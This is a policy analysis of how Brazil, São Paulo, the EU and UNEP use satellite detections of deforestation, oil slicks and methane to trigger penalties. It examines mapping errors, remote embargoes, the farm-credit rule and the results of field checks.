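The registry's software makes accurate declarations harder. CSR/UFMG (2025), a research centre at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, calls it obsolete. It works offline and relies on satellite images that are worse than some now available for free. Users also have to draw watercourses by hand, even large rivers that national maps already show. The state has analysed and validated only 7.2% of entries, according to Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) in *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, a briefing from Brazil's national farm confederation.

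Small errors add up along a boundary. Suppose that a farmer in the Amazon draws one side of the property 60 metres too far out for 2 kilometres, and the neighbour then clears land right up to the true boundary. The overlap is

60 m × 2,000 m = 120,000 m² = 12 hectares

The credit rule tolerates an overlap of up to 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 in the Cerrado and 2 in the Atlantic Forest. The area of the neighbour's clearing assigned to the wrong farm is almost twice the Amazon limit and six times the Atlantic Forest limit. Along those 2 kilometres, an error of just over 31 metres, or less than half a millimetre on a 1:75,000 map, would be enough to exceed the Amazon limit.

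INPE's analysts would disregard the 12-hectare overlap as a mapping discrepancy, because it lies entirely within their 60-metre tolerance. Almeida and colleagues say nobody should use such an overlap as grounds for inspections, embargoes or credit refusals. If an overlap extends beyond that tolerance, an analyst has to look at it.

But the environment ministry describes its own method for the credit list as a "simple intersection" of the two maps, with no significant changes to either. Its account includes the area limits but no 60-metre test. The method also adds together all the overlaps on a property since July 2019, so several small, narrow strips along different sides could together exceed the limit.

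A farmer in this position could have trouble getting the mistake corrected. The ministry sends anyone who disputes a PRODES outline to INPE, but INPE doesn't review overlaps that fall within its tolerance. The outline is also correct, since the neighbour did clear the land. The farmer would have to correct the boundary in the CAR or persuade the bank with a technical report.

A distance test and an area limit catch different errors. The area limit excludes small overlaps wherever they are, including real clearing in the middle of a farm, but it doesn't protect a farm with a long, slightly misplaced boundary. The distance test protects that farm but misses some real offences. For example, a landholder could clear a 60-metre strip along 2 kilometres of a neighbour's existing clearing, removing 12 hectares of forest, and the overlap would look like a mapping error.

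MapBiomas suggests that banks set a minimum overlap suited to each region, and its reports give both the total size of a clearing and how much of it lies inside the property. If the neighbour in the example had cleared 240 hectares, only 5% of the clearing would fall on the misdrawn farm. That would be a good reason to check the neighbouring property first, though it wouldn't prove who did the clearing.

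Many families in a land-reform settlement or a traditional community may come under a single CAR entry, so if one family clears land, all of them could lose their credit. MapBiomas recommends separate procedures for such shared land. The ministry initially left settlements and traditional communities off its list, and the May 2026 resolution gives them until January 2028.

Even an accurate property boundary doesn't show who cleared the land. The owner may have bought it after the clearing, or a tenant or an invader may have cut the trees. Senado Federal has published a complaint that IBAMA often imposed embargoes based on satellite data without checking the site or proving who was responsible. IBAMA's defence is that an embargo applies to the land rather than the person. Similarly, courts can require a new owner to restore land that a previous owner cleared.

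### Orchards, pasture and eucalyptus

Farm groups have attacked the credit rule by citing ordinary farm work that PRODES showed as clearing. Goulart and colleagues describe farmers who lost access to credit or insurance after removing an old fruit orchard, preparing fallow land for planting or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. At an April 2026 meeting of the farm caucus in Congress, caucus president Pedro Lupion described a commercial persimmon orchard whose owner had to cut down and replant the trees, according to the agricultural consultancy DATAGRO. DATAGRO's president, Plínio Nastari, gave the clearing of pasture as another example.

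If these accounts are accurate, some of the cases are errors in PRODES. The land did change, but PRODES is supposed to map the loss of native vegetation, and persimmon trees and eucalyptus plantations are not native vegetation in Brazil. The mask that hides previously cleared land should prevent this mistake. It can fail if an analyst mistook the orchard for natural forest when INPE made the original base map, or if the mask left out the earlier clearing.

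Pasture is harder to classify. A rancher who cuts shrubs on land cleared decades ago isn't destroying native vegetation as PRODES defines it. But ranchers in the Cerrado also graze cattle on natural grassland, and ploughing that up to sow another grass does destroy native vegetation. The rancher might call both "clearing pasture". Under the Forest Code, land can count as fallow for at most five years after farming stops. After that, a farmer who clears the regrowth may need a permit.

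Critics often use "false positive" for all of these situations and for lawful clearing. According to DATAGRO, PRODES had recorded 5.4 million positive results on rural properties by October 2025. An expert at the meeting warned that some were false positives, by which the expert meant cases where PRODES had detected vegetation loss but there was no proof that the removal was legal or part of farming. By that definition, a real and illegal clearing could be a false positive. The following table separates the cases.

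| What happened | Is the PRODES outline correct? | Did the landholder break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud shadow looked like bare ground | No | No |
| The owner felled a planted orchard | No, the trees were not native | No |
| The owner cleared native forest with a valid permit | Yes | No |
| The owner cleared forest before the cut-off, but INPE dated it later | The place is right, but the date is wrong | Not under that rule |
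| A neighbour cleared forest across a misdrawn boundary | Yes | No |
| The owner cleared native forest after the cut-off without a permit | Yes | Yes |

Better images and better-trained analysts could reduce the errors in the first two rows, and might narrow down the date in the fourth. They would not help with the permit or the neighbour, for which the agency needs reliable permit records and property boundaries.

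INPE's March 2026 reply to its critics doesn't cover orchards, pasture or eucalyptus, and its count of challenges stops in 2024. The government didn't adopt the credit rule until December 2024, so before then few farmers risked losing a loan over an outline.

The farm groups give examples but no error rate. Nassar, who supports the use of PRODES, says such errors are exceptions in the Amazon but accepts the farm groups' claim that they recur in the Cerrado. The best available check is Machado's sample from the Cerrado state of Goiás, where MapBiomas analysts rejected 10 of 943 outlines, or about 1%, because of farming. If that share applied to all 5.4 million of DATAGRO's positive results, about 54,000 would be wrong for this reason. This is only a rough illustration, but it shows how the map could be accurate, as INPE says, and still contain thousands of the errors the farm groups complain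 about.

In April 2026 the farm confederation asked the Supreme Court to suspend the credit rule, arguing in part that PRODES does not automatically separate legal from illegal clearing, DATAGRO reported. That argument doesn't depend on any error rate, and INPE agrees with the description of its map. The confederation and INPE disagree about whether a bank should stop a loan before anyone has determined whether the clearing was legal.

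### Methane plumes, oil slicks and unidentified ships

It is easier to establish who is responsible for a forest clearing, because the clearing stays where it is and, in Brazil, can be compared with a registry. Tracing gas, oil or ships is harder because gas and oil drift away from their source and ships leave the area.

Satellites that map methane globally have pixels several kilometres wide. A pixel of 5.5 by 7 kilometres covers 38.5 square kilometres, which in a busy oil field can include dozens of wells run by several companies. Investigators can look for the plume with a second satellite whose pixels are tens of metres wide. The gas is usually most concentrated near the source and spreads out downwind, so investigators can use the plume's shape and the wind direction to trace it to a particular site. Very light wind can prevent this by letting the gas pool, and the leak may stop before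 the second satellite passes over.

Even precise coordinates may not identify the company responsible. One operator's pipeline can run through another's well site, and several firms may share a processing plant. The release may also be lawful, since operators sometimes vent gas for safety or maintenance, and the image doesn't show why the gas escaped. A sensible first step is to ask the likely operators what was happening at the time and compare their answers with equipment records.

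The difficulty in tracing an oil slick to a ship is mostly timing. Investigators compare the slick with the tracks of ships that were broadcasting their positions, but first they have to estimate how long the oil has been drifting. If a slick lies 6 kilometres to the side of a shipping lane and wind and currents have moved it at about 1 kilometre per hour, the ship responsible would have passed about six hours earlier. But if the true speed could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 kilometres per hour, the ship could have passed between 5 and 7.5 hours earlier. With a ship every 20 minutes, seven or eight ships would have passed in that period.

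The evidence is much stronger if the radar image shows a ship at the end of a fresh trail of oil. Even then, the discharge could be legal. International rules allow ships to discharge water containing very small amounts of oil under certain conditions, and radar can't measure the concentration. Oil can also come from a natural seep or an old wreck, so a nearby ship may have nothing to do with it.

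When a detected vessel isn't broadcasting its identity, investigators know only its position, the time and its rough length. They can look for ships of that size whose transponders went silent nearby, but the search area may be large. Six hours after its last signal, a ship travelling at 10 knots could be up to about 111 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of nearly 39,000 square kilometres. Several ships may have gone silent within reach of the same spot, and the detected vessel may never have had a transponder.

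The missing signal doesn't prove an offence either, since signals can fail or get lost in crowded waters. A single radar image doesn't show whether a boat is fishing or just passing through. Investigators need the vessel's name to check whether it has a licence. If the crew has broadcast a false identity, the name in the tracking data may belong to another ship.

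## What happened when Brazil let satellite records trigger penalties?

Brazil has attached penalties to satellite records through remote embargoes, which IBAMA has issued since 2016, and through the farm-credit rule. The credit rule applied for only six weeks in 2026 before the government postponed it, so most of Brazil's experience comes from the embargoes.

### Embargoes from a desk

Jair Schmitt, IBAMA's acting president, told Mongabay that the agency issues around 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering about 500,000 hectares, and that roughly half are issued remotely. Another Mongabay report gives a lower count of 3,520 embargoes across Brazil in the first nine months of 2025, with 60% of them in the Amazon, which is a rate of about 2,800 a year there. The two counts may treat collective embargoes differently.

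Before issuing an embargo, an official checks whether a permit covers the clearing. According to the IBAMA technical note that Franco forwarded to the Senate, staff search Sinaflor, the national permit database, and consult state records. The note lists portals for Amazonas, Mato Grosso and Pará.

The permit search protects people who cleared land lawfully. About 90% of forest clearing in the Amazon is illegal, Mongabay reports, so without the search, about one embargo in ten would be a mistake. Suppose the search finds 80% of the valid permits. Out of 1,000 clearings, IBAMA would embargo the 900 illegal ones and 20 lawful ones, so about 2% of its embargoes would be mistakes. If the search found only half of the permits, about 5% would be mistakes. At 2,000 remote embargoes a year, those rates would produce about 43 or 105 mistakes, not counting any caused by errors in the map. The real number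 could be higher, because the 90% figure may depend on incomplete permit records.

A 2024 decree also allowed IBAMA to embargo many clearings in one public notice if they involve the same type of offence. IBAMA groups the clearings by municipality and has concentrated on places with a lot of clearing, such as those that lost at least 80 square kilometres of forest in the latest PRODES year. By December 2025 these notices covered 3,830 properties.

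| State | Properties under collective embargo | Embargoed area (hectares) | Average per property (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pará | 1,636 | 27,245 | 16.7 |
| Acre | 1,033 | 11,947 | 11.6 |
| Rondônia | 819 | 13,420 | 16.4 |
| Amazonas | 314 | 4,978 | 15.9 |
| Mato Grosso | 28 | 278 | 9.9 |

Almost half of these properties are in Acre and Rondônia, for which IBAMA's note names no state permit portal.

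IBAMA's president at the time, Rodrigo Agostinho, argued that the notices were precise because they affected less than 2% of registered properties in Acre and less than 0.5% in Pará and Amazonas. But the share of farms affected doesn't indicate how many of the 3,830 embargoes were mistakes.

IBAMA also cites the 94.5% overall accuracy of the 2014 PRODES map of Mato Grosso as a reason it needs fewer field visits. The map's precision, 88.4%, is more relevant, although most of the errors lay along the edges of real clearings.

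The agency also had an area target, and land embargoed by mistake would count toward it. An emergency plan the federal government submitted to the Supreme Court called for embargoes on 300,000 hectares in the Amazon and the Pantanal in 2025.

### The 2025 embargoes in Pará

On 6 May 2025 the government announced embargoes on 545 properties in Pará, most of them near Castelo dos Sonhos, a district of Altamira. Mongabay described this as one of Brazil's largest uses of remote sensing to punish farming linked to deforestation. The order named 615 ranchers and farmers and gave them until 6 June to remove their livestock. They could appeal, but Mongabay expected them to miss that month's farm credit deadline anyway.

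Those named included two daughters of a rancher whom federal police accuse of using relatives as fronts to occupy public land. Other residents objected that they had a right to a defence. A delegation of politicians and farmers went to Brasília to protest, and Mongabay traces the later bill against remote embargoes to their anger.

IBAMA's case for continuing is mostly about cost. An embargo costs around 50 reais per hectare if an agent travels to the site and 3.54 reais if the agent issues it from a desk. An agent can issue up to ten embargoes a day from a desk, compared with two in the field, but at ten a day each case gets less than an hour.

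These figures give a rough estimate of a ban's cost. If the remote embargoes cover half of the 500,000 hectares, replacing them with field visits would cost about 11.6 million reais ($2.3 million) more a year and take 1,000 agent-days instead of 200. IBAMA has about 750 inspectors for the whole country, so this would be a burden but not an impossible one. The real difference is probably larger, because agents travel in teams and some sites are too remote or too dangerous to visit.

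Owners who did clear illegally can get an embargo lifted by bringing the property into line with the law, but they may have to wait for a state agency to analyse its CAR entry. Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (2025), the finance ministry's proposal for changing the credit rules, describes this analysis as a necessary condition for ending an embargo over clearing. State agencies have analysed only a small share of entries, so an owner could do everything the law requires and remain under embargo. The government has partly acknowledged the problem by letting such owners borrow until 30 June 2027 if they can prove they are actively working to bring the property into compliance.

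### How the credit rule works

Farms under embargo in the Amazon have been ineligible for rural credit since 2008, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Crédito rural e sustentabilidade*. The new rule does not require an embargo. An overlap between a farm and a clearing recorded by PRODES is enough to stop the loan until the farmer produces the required document.

To build its list of affected properties, the environment ministry uses a program that adds up the PRODES clearings on each one after July 2019 and compares the total with a limit:

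| Biome | A property goes on the list if clearing exceeds |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.25 hectares |
| Cerrado, Pantanal | 5 hectares |
| Atlantic Forest, Caatinga, Pampa | 2 hectares |

If a property lies in more than one biome, the higher limit applies. A farm with 6 hectares of clearing would go on the list if it were entirely in the Cerrado, but not if one corner extended into the Amazon. A property with a suspended or cancelled CAR entry goes on the list with any amount of clearing. According to the Ministério da Fazenda, the limits don't exempt a property under a current embargo either.

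The program never checks for permits. Before the rule took effect, a research group at ESALQ, the University of São Paulo's agricultural college, worked with the finance ministry to try to check them. The group matched PRODES clearings to properties and searched IBAMA's databases for authorisations, but it couldn't establish which clearings were legal, partly because the databases don't contain every state permit. The government therefore knew in December 2025 that the list would include some farmers who had broken no law.

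A farmer on the list can still get a loan by submitting a permit, a restoration plan or a technical report. In May 2026 Banco Central do Brasil added another option, a commitment signed with the state environmental agency to regularise the property. The lender has to decide whether the documents are good enough.

André Lima, who leads the environment ministry's work against deforestation, said the rule had turned every bank manager handling subsidised credit into "an inspector of illegal deforestation", according to *Brazil enlists bank managers to combat deforestation* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Gulf Today. This overstates what bank managers can do. They can check that a permit exists and covers the right property, but they may have little basis for judging a remote-sensing report and will rarely see the land.

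Brazil's bank federation told AP that lending would continue and that farmers with an alert could get their loans by proving compliance. The farm confederation, CNA, countered this sort of assurance in its Supreme Court case by arguing that credit stops completely while the bank considers the evidence. Both can be right, because a farmer may get the loan too late to plant. CNA also complains that the rule sets no deadline for the bank's answer.

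### Six weeks in force

The National Monetary Council, which sets the rules for farm credit, has postponed the check twice. The council measures property size in fiscal modules, a unit that ranges from 5 to 110 hectares depending on the municipality.

| Property size | Start date set in December 2024 | Start date set in December 2025 | Start date set in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 modules | 2 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 4 January 2027 |
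| More than 4 and up to 15 modules | 2 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Up to 4 modules | 2 January 2026 | 4 January 2027 | 3 January 2028 |

The second postponement came on 12 May 2026, after banks had applied the rule to larger properties for six weeks. Accounts from those weeks are mainly complaints from farmers and assurances from banks, and they don't show how many loans the banks refused or how many blocks the banks later lifted.

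The finance ministry said the first postponement was needed because banks had to prepare their systems and small farmers needed more time. In a briefing for CNA, Goulart and colleagues write that the confederation met the planning minister and asked the agriculture minister to intervene, and they present the delay as a result of this lobbying. The agriculture ministry itself had argued for scrapping the rule, according to Gulf Today.

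There was also a reasonable argument for starting with large farms. In the ESALQ study, properties of less than four modules made up 85% of those that might lose access to credit but accounted for only 33% of the clearing. The average larger property had cleared more than 11 times as much. Checking only the larger ones would cover two thirds of the cleared area while putting far fewer people at risk of a wrongful block. Small farmers are also less likely to be able to afford a technical report. This supports the order in which the rule takes effect, but it doesn't explain why the largest properties were given another delay in May.

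The rule covers about $53 billion in loans, or roughly a third of Brazil's rural credit. Climate Policy Initiative found that about 17% of rural lending from 2020 to 2024 went to farms on land deforested between 2020 and 2023, Gulf Today reports. MapBiomas used a different measure and found that about 15% of public rural credit from 2019 to 2025, or 92.4 billion reais, went to properties with alerts for clearing or degradation, according to Gazeta Digital's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi para as áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026). These shares are measures of how much lending the check could affect, not how much money financed illegal clearing, because some of the clearing was lawful and a loan may have paid for work on another part of the farm.

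In October 2026 the news organisation Repórter Brasil reported on the effects of the delays. Bronoski identified farms in Mato Grosso that had records of illegal clearing and received subsidised loans. They might not have received the loans if banks had applied the check from January, though some might still have qualified, for example by submitting a restoration plan.

Ojeda (2026), in *BB e Sicredi liberaram crédito a fazenda no PI onde Ibama apontou*, reported that a farmer in the north-eastern state of Piauí obtained two loans totalling 7.9 million reais after IBAMA had cited him for illegal clearing. His wife obtained another loan for 600,000 reais. The banks could have learned about the clearing from IBAMA's records, without a new satellite check.

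Banks sometimes act on such information. They cut subsidies on at least 101 farm loans in 2026 after finding environmental or labour violations, according to central bank data in Repórter Brasil's *Banks cut agricultural subsidies over deforestation and slave labor cases*. That total includes slave labour cases, so the number involving clearing may be lower.

CNA challenged the rule in the Supreme Court on 15 April 2026, during the six weeks in which it applied. CNA argues that the rule presumes guilt, because farmers lose access to credit before they can show that they complied with the law. The case went to Justice Gilmar Mendes, DATAGRO reported. The rule's postponement, 27 days after the filing, removed the threat to that year's loans but did not settle whether the government may impose such a rule.

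CNA also supports two proposals in Congress. One would cancel the relevant parts of the credit rules, and the other would limit environmental conditions on farm loans to those already in the Forest Code. The satellite map is only part of CNA's objection. According to DATAGRO, the farm caucus in Congress said that nobody questions the efficiency of PRODES and that the problem is legal uncertainty.

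### Do few complaints mean few errors?

INPE answers requests to correct a PRODES outline within 60 days, which is reasonable for correcting a map, but the landholders in Pará had only a month to remove their cattle. A correction also has to reach the credit list. The Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima updates the clearing data whenever INPE publishes a new version, and it initially planned to update property boundaries every 15 days.

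INPE presents the small number of complaints (683 of about 6.5 million outlines by 2024) as evidence of quality. But that number depends on several things besides the number of errors:

complaints = errors × share of owners who know of the outline × share of those with a reason to object × share of those who file a request

Two invented cases show the difficulty.

| | Accurate map, well-known procedure | Less accurate map, little-known procedure |
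|---|---|---|
| Outlines with an error | 0.1%, or 6,500 | 1%, or 65,000 |
| Owners who know of the outline | 50% | 10% |
| Of those, owners with a reason to object | 40% | 20% |
| Of those, owners who file a request | 50% | 50% |
| Complaints | 650 | 650 |

Both cases produce nearly as many complaints as INPE received, although one map has ten times as many errors as the other. We therefore can't tell from the count alone which case is right.

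Many owners had little reason to check the outlines, which go back to 2001, more than a decade before the CAR gave officials a national register of farm boundaries to compare with them. Someone occupying public land illegally is unlikely to write to INPE, a federal institute, about the date of a clearing. Farmers who have a valid permit, or whose declared boundary is slightly wrong, have good reason to object, but INPE can't help them.

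Some farmers already had a financial reason to complain before the new credit rule. Brazil's Senate held a hearing about loans that BNDES, the national development bank, had blocked over supposedly illegal clearing mapped by satellite. The hearing also covered credit lines blocked since October 2022. So INPE's count includes a period when a satellite outline could keep some borrowers from getting a loan. That makes the low number slightly more reassuring, but BNDES handles only part of Brazil's farm lending.

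INPE removed or redated about 45% of the contested outlines, which also weakens its argument. People apparently complained mainly when they had a good case. If weak complaints were common, the low number of complaints would be better evidence that dissatisfied owners knew how to object.

None of this shows that PRODES has many errors. The sample-based accuracy studies are much better evidence of whether it does than complaints are. Requests filed since April 2026 would be more informative than older ones, because the credit rule gave many more owners a reason to check the map. A still better test would be to draw a random sample of properties from the credit list and check whether each recorded clearing was real, correctly dated, assigned to the right farm and illegal.

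### Satellite evidence in court

Brazilian courts generally accept satellite images as proof that vegetation has disappeared, as the rulings in the MapBiomas guide show. In 2020 a panel of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for most questions of federal law, ruled that a suit over clearing detected by satellite could go ahead even though the defendant was unknown. In 2021 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, recommended that judges use satellite data alongside other evidence in environmental cases.

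Courts are stricter about how the state notifies people. IBAMA's note cites a 2021 decision by the same court that official publication can replace personal notice only in exceptional cases, when the person is undetermined, unknown or has no definite address. IBAMA argues that these conditions are common in the Amazon because landholding is complicated and many occupants are hard to reach. But it also says it used the CAR to identify the declared owners, and the Pará order named 615 people. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since a declared owner may not be the real occupant, but IBAMA could still have tried to contact the people it had named.

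The Supreme Court has so far let IBAMA continue. In October 2025, at the request of federal government lawyers, it suspended 22 lawsuits against the embargoes. In November it clarified that it had also suspended the effects of any rulings in those cases. IBAMA could keep issuing precautionary embargoes as long as landholders got a hearing, which could come afterwards. The suspension lasts until the court decides otherwise or rules in a related case, also before Justice Mendes.

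This makes the promise of a later hearing less convincing for the landholders in those 22 cases. Any of them who had already persuaded a judge to block an embargo lost that protection. They could still appeal within IBAMA, but that was the agency that had imposed the embargo.

### A hearing before or after the embargo

On 20 May 2026 the lower house passed a bill by Lúcio Mosquini, a congressman from Rondônia, to restrict embargoes based only on satellite data. The bill still needed the Senate's approval, although Mongabay reported that Congress had passed it. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), it went to the Senate's Constitution and Justice Committee on 10 August, and by 18 August it was with Senator Jaques Wagner for his report. Remote embargoes remained legal at that point.

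Accounts of the bill emphasise two different requirements. Before the vote, Mongabay wrote that IBAMA would have to notify people and let them present a defence before an embargo took effect. Particle.news' *Brazil’s Lower House Fast-Tracks Bill Curbing Remote Environmental Embargoes*, a news summary, adds that people would have an undefined "reasonable period" to reply. After the vote, Mongabay wrote that officials could act immediately only if they confirmed the clearing on the ground.

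Ground checks and prior notice would catch different mistakes. An inspector at the site can see whether an orchard was mistaken for native forest, but not whether the owner had a permit. An owner who is notified can send a copy of the permit without anyone travelling to the farm. Most wrongful embargoes probably involve documents, dates or boundaries, since PRODES rarely records a clearing where nothing changed. Prior notice would therefore probably catch more mistakes than a ground check, at a much lower cost.

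Mosquini presents the bill as a matter of due process, arguing that farmers should have time to clarify the facts before the state blocks their land. The practical case for this is that an owner who sells cattle within a month because of a mistaken embargo can't get the herd back by winning an appeal. A temporary Senate subcommittee on embargoes had already recommended personal notice, milder measures for problems the owner can fix, and lifting embargoes as soon as the owner signs an agreement to fix them.

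IBAMA treats embargoes as precautions. It replies that if it had to follow a separate procedure for each of the thousands of clearings detected every year, owners could remove the timber, plant pasture and profit from the land before it could act. It also considers personal notice unworkable across remote parts of the Amazon.

Marina Silva, the former environment minister, warned of the danger to inspectors. In March 2025 about 30 people ambushed five agents during an operation against illegal logging. Silva also compared the bill to a rule that a speeding fine counts only if an officer hands it to the driver in person. The comparison is a good argument against compulsory ground checks but a weaker one against prior notice, because Brazilian drivers caught by a speed camera receive a notice and can submit a defence before the authorities impose the fine.

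The urgency of an embargo also depends on the satellite data behind it. DETER alerts can reach IBAMA while someone is still felling trees, so even a short delay may allow more clearing. But IBAMA bases its collective embargoes on PRODES, a yearly map, and applies them to land cleared in recent years, where the trees are already gone. An immediate embargo can still stop the owner from grazing cattle there and preventing regrowth, but two weeks' notice would make little difference to land cleared a year earlier.

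A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the share of embargoes that are wrong, *T* the number of days that a wrongful embargo lasts before an appeal succeeds, and *D* the number of days' notice. Let *c* be the harm from one day of a wrongful embargo and *h* the harm from one more day of using illegally cleared land. If owners can clear up every mistake during the notice period, giving notice first does less harm when

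q × T × c > (1 − q) × D × h

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of embargoes are wrong, appeals take 180 days and the notice period is 15 days. Prior notice is then better if a day of wrongful embargo is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a day of continued illegal use. If IBAMA decided appeals in 30 days, that threshold would rise to 9.5. Fast appeals can therefore provide much of the protection of a prior hearing. The comparison leaves out the risk that owners would use the notice period to sell timber or hide evidence. That risk strengthens IBAMA's case for embargoing without notice where clearing is recent.

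The Senate passed a separate bill to address slow decisions on 2 September 2026 and sent it to the lower house. According to Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026), the environmental agency would have to tell owners that a settlement is possible when it fines them or imposes an embargo. If an owner asked for a settlement and the agency did not answer within 60 days, economic penalties such as the loss of credit would stop automatically while the case continued.

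The deadline would put pressure on IBAMA, which can now leave an owner waiting indefinitely. But if the agency missed it, the embargo would be lifted automatically even if it was justified. Owners who had cleared illegally could regain access to credit because IBAMA had too few staff to reply in time. An owner who had done nothing wrong would have to ask for a settlement over someone else's clearing or use the ordinary appeal, and the Senate's account of the bill mentions no deadline for that appeal.

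## What do inspectors find when they check the alerts?

Some governments already require a check before a penalty takes effect, as Brazil's lower house voted to do in 2026. The results of these checks show how many alerts lead to a confirmed violation. The other alerts are harder to interpret, because an inspector who finds nothing may have arrived too late.

### São Paulo's field inspections

The state of São Paulo has looked for cleared vegetation in satellite images since 2011. *Monitoramento Ambiental por Imagens de Satélite* (2026), a presentation by the state's environment department (SEMIL), describes the procedure. Staff or software find a change in the vegetation and compare it with official records, including the national permit database. If the change still looks suspicious, they report it to the state's Environmental Police, whose officers visit the site and decide whether to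 penalise anyone.

| São Paulo, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 2,741 | |
| Not yet inspected | about 300 | 11% of those detected |
| Inspected | about 2,440 | 89% of those detected |
| Inspected and penalised | 1,151 | 47% of those inspected |
| Inspected but not penalised | about 1,290 | 53% of those inspected |

SEMIL doesn't break down the 1,290 cases that ended without a penalty. Some may have been false positives, such as a harvested eucalyptus plantation that looked like cleared forest. In others the forest may really have gone, but the owner had a permit that was missing from the databases, a storm had felled the trees, or the officers couldn't establish who was responsible. The precision of the alerts could therefore be anywhere from 47%, if all 1,290 were false positives, to 100%, if none were.

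The permit search comes before the visit, so lawful clearing should explain fewer of these cases than it would in a raw list of detections. Delay probably matters less too, since stumps and bare ground usually stay visible for months.

The programme also looks for much smaller clearings than PRODES. Since 2016 it has used images with 10-metre pixels and can detect changes of 400 square metres, roughly the size of a basketball court. About 84% of the changes it found were no larger than a hectare and 98% were no larger than 5 hectares. The main PRODES map of the Amazon only includes clearings of at least 6.25 hectares. Small changes are harder to interpret in an image, and landholders have more innocent reasons for making them, so the 47% can't be applied to PRODES.

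Neighbouring Paraná, which has issued penalty notices without a visit, doesn't have a comparable figure. If São Paulo had penalised every change without checking the site, more than half of its penalties would have contradicted what its officers decided after a visit. Some of those penalties may still have been just, because they would have fallen on real offenders whom the officers could not identify.

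The stakes for each landholder are often modest. In three examples from SEMIL, the police imposed fines of 990 reais for 0.3 hectares, 6,944 reais for 1.24 hectares and 53,793 reais for 6.14 hectares. Each case also led to an embargo. In the smallest case, sending officers to the site may well have cost the state more than the fine brought in.

### Oil slicks that disappear before anyone arrives

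CleanSeaNet is the European Union's satellite service for detecting oil at sea. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has run it since 2007. It sends alerts to the 22 coastal member states, and each country decides whether to send an aircraft or a boat and whether to punish anyone.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025) examined what countries did with 7,731 alerts from 2022 and 2023. The countries checked 44% of the alerts and confirmed pollution in 7% of the total. If they confirmed only slicks they had checked, about 16% of checks found pollution. The results differ widely between countries.

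| Country | Alerts | Checked | Confirmed, as a share of all alerts | Confirmed, as a share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1,188 | 88% | 3% | about 3% |
| France | 607 | 30% | 6% | about 20% |
| Denmark | 564 | 70% | 30% | about 43% |
| Sweden | 263 | 76% | 24% | about 32% |
| Netherlands | 258 | 60% | 23% | about 38% |
| Germany | 131 | 90% | 31% | about 34% |

Italy accounts for almost a third of the checks, so it has a large effect on the European figure. Without Italy, about 21% of checks found pollution. It seems unlikely that the same satellite service is ten times as accurate off Denmark as off Italy. The seas differ in wind, algae and shipping, but the countries also differ in how soon they check and what they send.

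The European Commission's 2023 impact assessment, which the auditors cite, found that the chance of confirming pollution depends on the time between the satellite image and the check. Oil spreads into a thinner film, some of it evaporates, and waves break up the rest. The slick also drifts, so a crew that goes to the coordinates in the alert may search the wrong patch of water. After six hours, a slick moving at 1 kilometre per hour could be 6 kilometres away, and the crew won't know in which direction unless they can predict the wind and current.

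To illustrate the possible effect of delay with invented numbers, suppose 60% of alerts are real slicks, an inspector who arrived immediately would confirm 90% of those, and the chance of confirming a slick halves every six hours.

| Delay before the check | Real slicks that inspectors can confirm | Share of all alerts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 48% |
| 6 hours | 45% | 27% |
| 18 hours | 11% | 7% |

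The precision of the alerts is 60% in every row, but after 18 hours the inspectors' results would make more than nine in ten alerts look false. The same problem occurs with crop fires, because a farmer may plough in the ash before an inspector arrives.

Many CleanSeaNet alerts probably aren't illegal oil discharges. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) warns that a detection may be sewage, garbage, an algal bloom or an upwelling of deep water. It may also be oil that was discharged legally. Offshore platforms are allowed to discharge water that comes up with oil and gas. This water still contains a little oil, which in some weather collects into a visible sheen. An inspector could find the sheen exactly where the satellite showed it and have nobody to penalise.

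When inspectors confirm an illegal discharge, they still have to identify the polluter. German surveillance aircraft found 130 pollution incidents in the North Sea and Baltic in 2025, and the authorities identified the polluter in 48 of them, or 37%, up from 25% the year before (Boerger 2026, *130 spills discovered in the North and Baltic Seas*). Aircraft crews had seen the pollution in these cases, so the failure to identify a polluter is little evidence that a detection was wrong. The auditors don't say how many penalties followed CleanSeaNet alerts, but they cite the Commission's finding that legal follow-up and penalties remained relatively low.

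The European Commission's *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025), its reply to the auditors, says that nobody can properly assess how reliable the alerts are until July 2027, when countries must start reporting their checks. The first reports on penalties are due by 30 June 2028. The Commission plans to judge how effectively countries act by comparing the number of checks with the number of confirmations. That ratio depends on both the accuracy of the alerts and the speed of the response. A country whose crews always arrived late would score badly even if every alert it received was right, so the reports will need to include the delay and the equipment used. The Commission calls the time of observation and the type of equipment crucial.

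### When the operator does the checking

Inspectors can't easily visit a gas field in another country, so the main international system for methane, the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), leaves the check to governments and the companies that run the sites. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched MARS as a pilot in 2023. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance that the International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote with UNEP's help, explains how it works.

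Software scans new satellite images for possible plumes. At least two specialists then examine each candidate independently. They look for cloud, smoke and misleading patterns on the ground, and check whether the plume fits the wind direction and earlier observations at the site. Analysts match the plume to a facility and a likely operator. UNEP usually notifies the government within one to seven days of the satellite pass. It publishes the detection 30 days later, along with whether anyone has replied.

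The IEA recommends deadlines that depend on the size of the leak and whether the site has leaked before. They are binding only if a government makes them so. In the most urgent cases, an official should open a file within 24 hours and contact the operator within another 24. The operator then has five days to find the source and ten to return a form that explains the cause and any repair. In the least urgent cases, the operator has 15 days to find the source and 30 to return the form.

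The operator first checks its own records, such as maintenance logs and data from control equipment. If those don't explain the plume, it sends people to look for the leak. In Kazakhstan, workers found a leaking valve by sight, sound and smell, and by applying soap foam, which bubbles where gas escapes. They repaired it quickly.

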